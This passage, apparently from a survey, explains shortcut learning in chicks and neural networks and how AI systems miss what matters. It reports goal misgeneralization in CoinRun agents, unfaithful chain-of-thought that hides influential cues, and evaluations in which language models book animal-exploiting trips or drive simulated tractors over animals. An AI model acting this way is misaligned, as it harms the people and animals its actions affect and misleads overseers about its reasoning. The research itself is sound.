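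*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found a more extensive match between chicks and networks. Some of its networks learned to represent images similarly if they appeared close together in time, on the assumption that such images usually show the same thing. These networks tended to do well and badly on the same views as the chicks. Chicks also seem to depend on timing. Wood and Wood (2018) found that chicks needed to see an object change smoothly to recognise it well from new views.

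However, the researchers tested the networks differently from the chicks. They used labelled images to train a probe to identify the object from the network's activity. This test does not show that the network would have used that information itself. The chicks received no labels and had to show what they had learned by where they went.

Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) made a closer comparison in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*. They raised complete artificial chicks, which saw through a camera, moved around the virtual chamber and learned by reinforcement from a reward generated inside the agent. Some came to prefer the object they had grown up with, as real chicks do after imprinting. But nearly all the real chicks recognised their object from new views, while the artificial ones tended to recognise it only from familiar ones. The artificial chicks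 also varied more in what they learned.

Chicks and machines differed more when the background changed. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for comparing object segmentation across animals and machines*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) raised chicks with one object rotating in front of one background, then tested them with new backgrounds and new views. All the chicks still recognised the object. The researchers tried several learning algorithms in artificial chicks, and none succeeded. The artificial chicks had learned representations that depended on the background.

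During the first week, the object and the background always appeared together, so nothing in the chick's experience showed which of them to follow. Reynolds's two pigeons faced the same choice between the red light and the white triangle, and they chose differently from each other. Every chick chose the object, which suggests that chicks bring a strong bias to the task. The machines that researchers tried did not have this bias.

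The design does not show what the bias is. Chicks might separate the object from the background because it moves, or because of how their eyes and brains develop before hatching. The chicks and machines also did not have exactly the same experience. A game engine only approximates what a chick sees, and a chick can also feel its body and hear itself. A failure is evidence only about the algorithms tested, and a better algorithm might succeed in the same chamber.

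A machine's success is easier to interpret. If a network without inborn knowledge of objects learns to recognise one from a chick's visual experience, such knowledge is not necessary for that task, although a chick may still have it. Researchers could test explanations of the chicks' bias by building one proposed mechanism at a time into an artificial chick. If a detector for things that move against a still background made the artificial chick follow the object against new backgrounds, the detector would be enough to produce the chicks' behaviour. Damaging or blocking the corresponding circuit in real chicks could then show whether they rely on it too.

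## Experiments on which features neural networks use by default

The experiments with artificial chicks could not show how much easier it was for their networks to use the background than the object. With synthetic data, researchers can set how well a feature predicts the answer and how easily a network can extract it, then see which feature the network relies on.

### Setting predictivity and availability separately

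Hermann and colleagues built each example from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. They drew each number at random from a bell curve centred on a positive value if the example's label was +1, or on the matching negative value if it was −1. The farther the centre is from zero, the more often the number's sign matches the label. For the core feature, they always used a centre of 1.28, which gives a predictivity of 0.9. For the shortcut, they tried several values, including 1.04, which gives a predictivity of 0.85.

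To create the network's 100 inputs, the researchers multiplied each of these two numbers by an availability factor, spread it across the inputs in a fixed random pattern, and added the two patterns. If the shortcut's factor is 64 times the core feature's, the shortcut accounts for nearly all the variation in the input. But the researchers added no noise, so a simple calculation could still recover both numbers exactly. A network that neglects the core feature therefore isn't doing so because the information is missing.

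Each network trained on 3,200 examples. The researchers then tested it on 900 new inputs, which combined 30 values of one feature with 30 values of the other. In half of these the two features had opposite signs, so the network's answer could match only one of them. As long as the answers match each feature at least half the time, the researchers' measure of reliance works out as:

reliance = 2 × (share of answers matching the shortcut − share matching the core feature)

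A network that always follows the shortcut matches it 100% of the time and the core feature 50% of the time, by chance, so it scores 1. A network that always follows the core feature scores −1.

Some reliance on the shortcut is sensible, because the shortcut carries information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated how much the best possible classifier for the same data relies on the shortcut, and subtracted this from the network's reliance to get what they call the shortcut bias. When the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, the best classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. A network with a positive bias relies on the shortcut more than the best classifier does, though it may still rely more on the core feature than on the shortcut.

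### What increased the bias

When the core feature and the shortcut both had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on whichever was more available. If the shortcut was sufficiently more available, they preferred it even when its predictivity was only 0.85, despite having thousands of examples in which the core feature was the better predictor.

The bias also depended on the network. Linear networks, which only add up weighted inputs however many layers they have, stayed close to the best classifier. Most networks also have a nonlinear step between layers, such as setting every negative number to zero. One hidden layer with such a step was enough to produce a bias, and deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. Scrambling the core feature through more layers also increased the bias, even when both features were equally large in the input.

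The researchers next turned the two hidden numbers into pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape encoded one of the features. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, and made the circle up to five times as large as the square. When the two colours were equally predictive, the network relied too much on the larger shape. When the circle was four times as large, the network relied too much on it even if its colour was less predictive than the square's.

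Backgrounds usually take up more of a photograph than the object in front of them, so size may help explain why image networks so often rely on backgrounds. Hermann and colleagues tested this with Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of land birds and water birds in front of land or water. The type of bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive in training, networks made many more mistakes on birds in front of the wrong background, far more than the best classifier would. They relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, or when they removed parts of the background, blurred it or took away its colour. Such changes also affected a network that had already trained on a large collection of photographs.

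The delivery robot's engineers could face the same problem even after including wet floors in the reward. If cleaners usually put a large yellow sign beside a wet patch, the robot might learn to avoid the signs and still drive through water that has no sign beside it.

### The kernel account

Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to explain the bias. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input would change the network's output on another. In an extremely wide network, it hardly changes during training, so researchers can calculate, without training the network, what it would learn.

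The researchers calculated how the learned function would change if one feature became more or less available. For a network with one nonlinear hidden layer, the function is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 if this quantity is positive, and less sensitive if it is negative:

(a₁μ₁)² − (a₂μ₂)²

Here a is a feature's availability factor and μ is the centre of its bell curve, which is higher for a more predictive feature. Greater availability can therefore make up for lower predictivity. With centres of 1.28 for the core feature and 1.04 for the shortcut, the network becomes more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature when the shortcut is only about 1.2 times as available.

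In a linear network, changing a feature's availability changes the size of the calculated function but not its shape. Linear networks are therefore unbiased under the theory, which matches the experimental results.

The formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The first eight derivatives are the same for both features and only the ninth differs, so small changes in availability would hardly reveal the difference. Hermann and colleagues also assumed that the examples in each class lie very close together, and replaced the kernel of a nonlinear network with a simpler approximation. Their proof that shortcut bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks therefore applies to a simplified network, and experiments support the claim for real ones.

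### Lopsided data and noisy training

Two theory papers from 2026 drop some of these assumptions. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* shows that the wide scatter of real examples within a class matters. It also finds that even a linear network can depend heavily on a shortcut if most training examples contain it.

In a simple case from that paper, the examples form clusters in perpendicular directions, each centred at a distance of 1 from the origin. The trained network gives a cluster's direction a weight of π/(V + π), where π is the cluster's share of the examples and V is the average variance within clusters. If V is 0.1, the weights are 0.9/1.0 = 0.9 for a cluster with 90% of the examples and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for a cluster with the other 10%. If V is 0, both weights are 1 and the imbalance disappears. Hermann and colleagues had assumed almost no variance within clusters, which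 ruled out this source of shortcuts.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The linear network in this calculation is also the best linear fit to its training data, so it would have no shortcut bias by Hermann and colleagues' measure, which compares a network with the best classifier. Its preference comes from unbalanced data, which engineers could correct by collecting more of the rare examples. The bias Hermann and colleagues found can arise even when the data are balanced.

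Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, object to a different assumption, that the kernel stays fixed. In real networks, the features change during training. They trained networks to classify coloured digits as low or high. The networks learned colour quickly and relied mainly on the digit only later. Adding random noise to the pictures made the networks rely more on colour, even though the noise carried no information about the answer.

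Noise in training had the opposite effect. A training program usually calculates each adjustment to the network from a small random batch of examples, because using all of them every time is slow. Smaller batches make the adjustments noisier, and in these experiments they reduced the shortcut bias.

To explain this, Li and colleagues treat each example as a player in a game that chooses to train either the part of the network that uses the shortcut or the part that uses the core feature. An example does better if the update for the whole batch also reduces the error on that example. In their model, training on all the examples at once settles on the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches lets training move from the shortcut to the core feature. But the model assumes that the network already has a separate part for each feature, so it cannot explain how a network comes to represent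 a neglected feature.

### Gradient starvation

Hermann and colleagues trained their networks to reduce the squared difference between the output and the right answer. Most classifiers instead use cross-entropy, a measure of error based on the probability the network assigns to the right answer. With cross-entropy, each example pushes the network's output with a strength of 1 minus that probability.

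Suppose a network chooses between two answers and initially gives each a probability of 0.5. A training example then pushes on the network with a strength of 0.5. If the network learns one feature well enough to give the right answer a probability of 0.95, the push falls to 0.05, and at 0.993 it falls to 0.007. Any other feature in that example then gets about a seventieth of the original push, however useful it might be.

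The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how features that appear in many examples slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined it in *Gradient Starvation*. By their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces how much the fully trained network responds to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified network when two features differ in strength and training on one affects the other.

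One experiment used points in a plane that formed two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. The researchers then moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just fit between them. The network now used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training and several standard methods of preventing overfitting did not help.

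In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, networks did move on from using colour to using the digit's shape. This is probably because the data differed. Horizontal position separated every crescent point correctly, which left almost no error for the network to reduce by learning anything else. Colour presumably gave the wrong answer for some digits, so the network could still reduce its error by learning their shape.

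Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which penalises the network for giving large outputs. This stops it from becoming very confident from one feature alone, so some error remains to train it on other features. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. A network trained the ordinary way scored 23.7% on the test, while one trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits.

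The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned to use colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, it was right 9.4% of the time, the same as the ordinary network, because both relied on colours that now usually indicated the wrong answer. But the network trained with spectral decoupling was less confident about colour, so when a digit was present, its shape could outweigh the colour. The method therefore gets a network to use a neglected feature alongside the shortcut.

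There are two reasons for caution about these figures. First, the researchers used the test pictures to choose the strength of the penalty, as they did for the rival methods. A designer who cannot foresee the change in conditions could not do that. Second, a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicted about 85% on average. A network trained in the ordinary way might therefore have relied on colour even without any starvation. Hermann and colleagues similarly object that the theory's notion of a feature's strength mixes predictivity with availability.

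An experiment on photographs of celebrities gave a similar result. Networks had to tell blond hair from dark hair, but blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. Networks trained in the ordinary way classified 94.6% of the test pictures correctly overall, but only 40.4% of those of blond men, their worst group. Spectral decoupling raised the lowest group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%. It needed four settings tuned separately for the purpose.

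*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* shows that a shortcut can still dominate a network's decisions when a penalty limits the network's confidence. Hermann and colleagues' networks were also biased when trained with squared error, so cross-entropy cannot be the whole explanation.

### How far this resembles blocking

Gradient starvation closely resembles blocking, in which a rat that already expects a shock after a noise learns little about a light added to the noise. In both cases, learning depends on error, and one predictor has already removed most of the error.

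The usual experiments on networks are closer to overshadowing than to blocking, since both features are present from the start and the network learns one of them faster. Fine-tuning, in which engineers train an already trained network on new examples, is a better parallel to blocking. If the network can get the new examples right using what it has already learned, there will be little error from which to learn the feature the engineers wanted to teach.

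Animals and neural networks also differ when an outcome is milder than expected. Rats learned to fear a newly added cue when they received one shock instead of the two they expected, perhaps because any surprise made them attend to the cue more. An ordinary network has no separate attention that surprise could raise. It learns from its error as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, so a missing shock would push it to treat the new feature as a sign of safety.

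Engineers can also keep the first feature from bringing the error close to zero by adding training examples in which that feature gives the wrong answer. Similarly, a trainer can show a pigeon the triangle and the circle equally often on red and on green. Experiments on game-playing agents have tested how many such examples are needed.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that received a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. The program generated many different levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

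After the agent learned to play well, the researchers put the coin in random places, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid monsters, so the new levels had not just confused it. The reward was also the one the designers intended. In training, "go right" and "go to the coin" had earned the same reward, and the agent had learned to go right.

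Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent stays capable in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its reward specified. To define it formally, they compare how likely the agent's movements would be if it were heading for some goal with how likely they would be if it were following a fixed set of responses. In a small grid, they calculated a probability above 0.999 that a path leading reliably to the wrong square was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that failed when the starting point changed. The calculation becomes impractical for anything much more complex than a grid.

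An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. The researchers estimated how often by counting how many invisible coins an agent would touch. The trained agent missed the coin less often than this estimate implied, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat. Developers of a proposed remedy repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023). They also found that an ordinary agent did slightly better than their baseline, but suggest that this may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

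The agent's network had two outputs. One chose the next move, and the other, called the critic, predicted how much reward was still to come. The critic's prediction was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and showing or hiding the coin did not discernibly change it. When the researchers changed the game so that the agent could pass through the end wall, the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept going through it in all 114 trials. The critic had therefore learned the shortcut "be at the wall", while the output that chose moves had learned "keep going right" from the same reward. Inspecting the critic would have misled the researchers about what the agent would do.

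When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent went for it far more reliably in the test, and more such levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) replicated the original result and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was also enough for the agent to find it anywhere in the test levels.

The amount of variety needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then retrained it with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, so it had to find the cheese itself to get the reward. In the test, it still tended to head for the corner unless the region was quite large.

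Two more experiments varied something other than position. In one, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted reward equally well in training, as they had for Reynolds's two pigeons. In the other, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The agents trained where keys were scarce, and nearly every key they collected led to a reward. When keys were plentiful, they went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

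Training gave all these agents too little incentive to distinguish the intended feature from its substitute. A few wet patches without warning signs might teach the delivery robot to avoid the water itself, but the engineers would first have to realise that it was following the signs. The coin experiment was easy to design only because the researchers already knew which two features to separate.

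### What an attention mechanism adds

Requiring an agent to select what it looks at might solve the problem. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) describes one such agent, AttentionAgent. It divides each picture into patches, uses an attention calculation to score how important each patch is to the others, and selects the patches with the highest total scores. The part that chooses its actions receives information only from those patches. Because each patch is either selected or not, training by small adjustments to the weights does not work well. The researchers instead used an evolutionary method that tries many variations of the weights and builds on the better ones.

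*Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tang and Ha, 2020) describes an agent that learned to drive a simulated car and to dodge fireballs. It mostly selected the edges of the road in the first game, and fireballs and monsters in the second. It also coped with some changes it had never encountered, such as higher walls or a different floor texture, apparently because it no longer received the details that had changed.

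The agent failed when Tang and Ha made larger changes to the scene. When they replaced the grass beside the road with videos, the car could no longer drive properly. When they replaced it with random noise, the agent selected only patches of noise and none of the road. The selection rule had worked on grass because the road's edges stood out against it, but the rule could not identify the new patches as irrelevant.

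They then trained a new agent on the noisy background from the start. It learned to get round the track, though not very well, and it still selected only noise. It seems to have located the road by how many of its selected patches lay to the left and to the right. The road influenced the agent by determining where the noise was missing, but someone who looked only at the selected patches would conclude that the road had no influence.

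Bramlage and Cortese (2021), in *Generalized attention-weighted reinforcement learning*, tested attention on three Atari games. They gave the agent a list of ready-made features, such as the position of the ball in *Pong*, so it didn't have to find features in a picture. The list had 8 features for *Pong*, 10 for *DemonAttack* and 41 for *Asteroids*.

Their starting point was a model of human learning in which each feature f has a value v(f) and an attention weight φ(f). The predicted reward is the sum of the weighted values:

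V = Σ φ(f) v(f)

After each outcome, the agent changes a feature's value in proportion to the prediction error and the feature's attention weight. It therefore learns more about the features it attends to, much as an animal learns more about a cue with a high α.

An agent that could only weight each feature separately improved a little at *Pong* but did not become competitive at any of the three games. A second version that could also combine features did well on all three. Bramlage and Cortese explain why with the example of crossing a road. A car's speed matters if the car is coming towards you but not if it is driving away, so no fixed weight for speed is right in both cases.

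A test of whether this agent could ignore irrelevant information added features from other games of the same kind running at the same time. These looked just like the real features but had no bearing on the agent's own game. With two or four times as many features, the agent still performed best overall, although a much larger convolutional network came close on the harder games. The agent's attention weights showed that it had learned to tell the relevant features from the irrelevant ones.

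It learned this from the reward, so it would probably have learned to ignore a wet floor just as well. Attention can help a learner use relevant features efficiently, but the reward still determines which features are relevant. AttentionAgent's selection could also fail when the surroundings changed, even though the reward had always depended on the road.

### Signs of the same problem in larger models

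These experiments used small networks and artificial tasks. Research on larger models has found similar behaviour, though without controlling predictivity and availability separately as Hermann and colleagues did. Much of this research concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or videos. Such a model can often guess the answer from the wording of the question alone, so it may rely on the text as a shortcut.

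Making models larger does not seem to be enough to fix this. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) reached that conclusion by comparing the accuracy of 194 models on the groups of pictures they handled worst. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) tested five models on completing text to fit a picture. Completions were less likely to be correct when the words strongly suggested a particular continuation, and more likely to be correct when the text covered the picture's content better. The coefficient for the effect of the words was −1.74 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and −1.91 for the 12-billion-parameter version. The larger model also benefited more from better coverage, so it made better use of the picture in that respect.

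Fine-tuning can make a model rely more on a text shortcut without lowering its score. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a fine-tuned model did as well as the original on Perception Test, a set of questions about videos, but its accuracy without the video had risen by 17 points. It had replaced part of what it used to get from the video with guesses from the text, even though the developers had filtered out training questions that a model could answer without watching. On another test, SSv2, the video contributed more after fine-tuning than before, so learning a text shortcut does not always make a model use the video less.

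Vision-language models may have visual information that they don't use. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) cites evidence that these models do worse at classifying images and judging depth than the visual networks they contain.

Shortcuts also affect how language models reason. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), researchers trained models on artificial arithmetic problems in which certain values of one number, such as 0, were directly related to the answer. The models skipped reasoning steps more often when one of those values appeared. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) placed misleading patterns in the examples given to large models before a question. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning lost less accuracy than the others and mentioned the pattern in their reasoning much more often. The other models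 almost never mentioned it, even when it greatly changed their answers. The models differed in more than their training method, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning made them more resistant.

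## Tests and field reports of whether finished systems notice what matters

Researchers who study a commercial language model cannot control how available or predictive a feature was in its training data, and usually don't know what the data contained. They have to test the finished system by giving it a situation that contains something important and seeing whether this changes what it says or does. The results depend heavily on whether they ask about the important feature or leave the system to take account of it while doing something else.

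### Stories that mark their own moral features

Moral sensitivity is the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation and act on them. Someone who finds a person injured in the street attends to the injury, not the day of the week. Most moral tests for language models require little of this ability. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, point out that test writers leave out irrelevant details, use words such as "steal" that reveal what is at stake, and usually end with an explicit dilemma. The reader can also assume that every detail was included for a reason.

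To see how much this helps, the researchers gave 12 ready-made cases from published collections to six models and 22 members of the public. Each had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement and say what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these points.

From these choices, the researchers calculated a score β for each model, with the human answers fixed at 0. The probability that a model's answer beats the human one is then:

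P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, which gives it a 58% chance of beating the human answer.

The researchers then made 12 new cases from an unpublished collection of stories. The relevant features now appeared among irrelevant details, and the researchers used GPT-4o to remove morally loaded words. They also added answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new judges. The table shows the models' chances of beating the human answer, converted from their scores for identifying relevant features.

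| Model | Ready-made cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

No model did clearly better than people at finding the relevant features in the new cases, and three did worse. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing those features. But no model differed clearly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, so the difficulty seems to be in finding the features. The philosophers did no better than anyone else.

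The comparison favored the humans, because for each case the researchers picked the best of several human answers but used the first answer from each model. They did this for both sets of cases, so it does not explain why the models lost their lead. A possible explanation is that the models could have been trained on the published cases but not the new ones. Twelve cases, all about dealings between people, are also a small sample, and newer models have since replaced all six of those tested.

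### Adding distractions to a thousand cases

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, although four of them had also worked on the earlier study. Their test, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 short cases written by GPT-5.4. The cases cover five kinds of moral concern, such as harm and fairness, in settings ranging from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders.

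The researchers distracted the models in three ways. They put a short emotional story, such as one about a picnic or a foul smell, before the case, put an unrelated chat there instead, or had GPT-5.4 add irrelevant details to the case itself. Two experts checked 30 of the rewritten cases and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed all the morally relevant features they could find, with and without the distraction.

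Human judges are expensive, and a language model can only judge the lists if it already has the ability under test. So the researchers measured whether each model's list stayed the same. They used another network to turn each feature on a list into 4,096 numbers, with similar numbers for phrases with similar meanings. For each feature on one list, they found the most similar feature on the other, and averaged these similarities. Identical lists would score 1, and lists for unrelated cases scored 0.61 on average.

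The number of features on the lists changed significantly for most combinations of model and distraction, but the content seemed to change little. Average similarity for each of the eight models was between 0.80 and 0.86. Under several distractions, a much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, scored close to the level for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect a severe failure.

The measure is less likely to detect a model dropping one important feature. Suppose a model lists eight features for the plain case. After a distraction is added, seven have a close match on the new list, each with a similarity of 0.9, but the eighth is missing and its nearest match scores only 0.6. The average is (7 × 0.9 + 0.6) / 8 ≈ 0.86, as high as the best models scored. In the hot-tub booking described earlier, the missing feature could be the pregnancy. The researchers also pooled three answers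 to each version of a case, so a feature counted as found even if a model mentioned it only once. Kilov and colleagues accept that the changes in the number of features might reflect moral differences that their measure is too coarse to register.

Stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient. As the researchers point out, a model that gave the same vague list for every case would be perfectly stable.

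### Why the two verdicts differ

*Discerning What Matters* compared models with people, while MORPH-1K compared each model with itself, so a model could be mediocre in the first comparison and stable in the second. The models in MORPH-1K were also more than a year newer, and the researchers had them reason at length before answering.

The cases differed too. In the 2025 study, the researchers removed morally loaded words, whereas MORPH-1K favored cases that scored highly on a dictionary of moral language and then added distractions to them. The important features in MORPH-1K probably still stood out, however many distractions surrounded them.

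In both studies, the researchers asked outright for the morally relevant features. Oka (2025) in effect did much the same with philosophers' favourite test of relevance. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka gave models ten facts about a city and asked which affected the way to the library. Several commercial models scored highly on Oka's own marking scheme. But being told that some of the facts matter is a large hint, and a delivery robot is not told that something about the floor matters.

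These tests could be improved by drawing on a critique that Haas and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news service, describes it through co-author Joshua May, a philosopher. The critique separates moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the relevant considerations. To test for competence, researchers should change both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to one's spouse becomes more acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party, but not if it happens on a Tuesday. MORPH-1K changed only irrelevant details. If it had also changed relevant ones, a model that always gave the same vague list would have failed.

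Haas and colleagues also warn that models sometimes give opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they choose from a list or answer in their own words. A result from one format may therefore not hold in another.

### Distractions that change what a model chooses

A model might keep listing the right features and still choose differently. Before MORPH-1K existed, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added emotional stories to prompts in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, but they measured choices and verdicts instead of lists of features. In one scenario, a model had to choose between helping and ignoring a hit-and-run victim. It had to answer with a single letter, which left no room for reasoning.

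After an unpleasant story, the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the moral action in such clear-cut scenarios fell by more than 30 percentage points on average. But this result comes from one small model, which also did worse after pleasant and neutral stories, so much of the fall may have come from the extra text, whatever its mood. Across all the models, unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most a little over 10 points more than neutral ones did. GPT-4.1, the only large model tested, showed no clear effect when it judged other people's behaviour.

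Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and made two of them more sensitive to it. Letting them reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it. This may partly explain why MORPH-1K found so much stability in large models that reasoned at length. None of these experiments has yet shown that the same model keeps listing the right features while its choices shift.

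*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) supports a favourable view of what models can do when asked. It re-examined an earlier test, MoReBench, and traced part of the models' poor results to the wording and coverage of the marking scheme. But it adds that a model can do well on structured dilemmas and still fail in messier settings, where it has to work out for itself what matters.

### Booking a trip when nobody mentions the animals

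Some hazards are not apparent from the instruction alone. In an example from *HomeGuard* (2026), heating food in a microwave is dangerous if the container is metal. Such hazards are much easier to notice when the model is told to look for them, as in *HomeSafeBench* (2025), where models inspect a home for dangers. In a more demanding test, researchers give the model an ordinary job without mentioning the hazard.

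Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as travel agents in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*. In one of the 13 scenarios, a user wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the model chooses from seven options, including a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and a flamenco show. The researchers varied the prices, ratings and order of the options, and recorded 156 results for each model.

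An agent choosing at random would, on average, book an option that involved no exploitation of animals 65% of the time. No model did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest with 64.7%, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored lowest with 19%.

Comparing the models with random choice may make them look worse than they are. The researchers wrote the harmful option to fit the user's request best, so an agent that only tried to satisfy the request would book it nearly every time. A low score shows that the animals' welfare did not outweigh the fit with the request, but not whether the model failed to notice the bull or noticed it and decided that the choice was up to the user.

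The researchers also ran the test with instructions saying that the model worked for a travel company that favours trips that are good for "the people, animals, and places" they touch. The instructions didn't say which options to avoid. Every model booked harmless options more often, by 17 to 77 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%, but GPT-4.1 reached only 54%. Most of the models could therefore identify which bookings harmed animals, but did not use this ability until the instructions made it relevant.

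Results also varied widely between activities. The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando 1% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2%. They tended to avoid an activity more often if its welfare problems had received more attention in web searches, news reports and Wikipedia (the rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly). Thirteen activities are too few to be confident in this pattern, but if it is real, the models may be using a shortcut, responding to whether people often call an activity cruel and not to what happens to the animal.

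### Paying to drive round a pig

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a simulated farm, where they control tractors that bring in corn. When something blocks the way, the tractor stops and the program tells the model what it is, for example a pig. This makes it much harder to explain a harmful choice by saying that the model overlooked the animal. The model can drive over the obstacle without using extra fuel, go round it for a little fuel, usually 2 units out of about 200, or use more to leave the field altogether. The tractors have enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything.

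One version of the instructions told the models that their team would be scored on harvest, cooperation and morality, without defining morality or mentioning animals. Five of the six reasoning models then drove over fewer than 6% of the animals they met, while all six drove over more than 84% when the instructions left out morality. The models nearly always avoided rocks, which damage the tractor and waste fuel, so they could steer around obstacles and took the penalties for hitting them into account.

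The program had put the word "pig" in the prompt, next to the option of driving over it, so the models had the information they needed. One general reminder made most of them use it, although the reminder didn't name animals as the one in the travel test did. But because the reminder presented morality as part of the score, the models may have been pursuing points. Some may also have treated the farm as a game in which animals are just obstacles, even though the instructions said to act as if it were real.

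The reminder was easy to undermine. When the researchers added four bullet points about how the tractor drives, Claude Sonnet 5 went from driving over 3% of the animals to 18%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 4% to 39%. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text made no difference, so the length of the prompt was not the cause. Similarly, models shown Shin's driving scenes, described earlier, reported far fewer dangers when strictly told to attend to something else.

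All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. Brazilek and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were protecting the farmer's property more than the animals. If they are right, a model that swerves may not be responding to the feature its designers intended.

Four models took both the travel test and the farm test, and they ranked differently on the two. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at booking harmless trips and the worst at sparing animals on the farm. Taking account of a harm nobody has pointed out and giving something up to avoid an obvious one seem to be different abilities, so a good score on one test is weak evidence about performance on the other.

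Comparing these results with those from MORPH-1K gives only weak evidence that models find what matters when asked and ignore it otherwise, because the tests used different models and subjects, and people disagree more about bullfights and camel rides than about most of the wrongs in moral test cases. Experiments that keep the model and the situation the same and change only the instructions or the question give better evidence. The hot-tub bookings, the simulated kitchens and both animal tests did this in one way or another, and all found a large gap.

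### The pedestrian outside the crosswalk

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the car's software did.

The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was going about 44 miles per hour. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the lane she was in, when she was walking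 steadily into the car's path.

The software recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. The car began to slow down 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian. The safety driver, who was meant to step in, had been looking at her phone, and the National Transportation Safety Board named this as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

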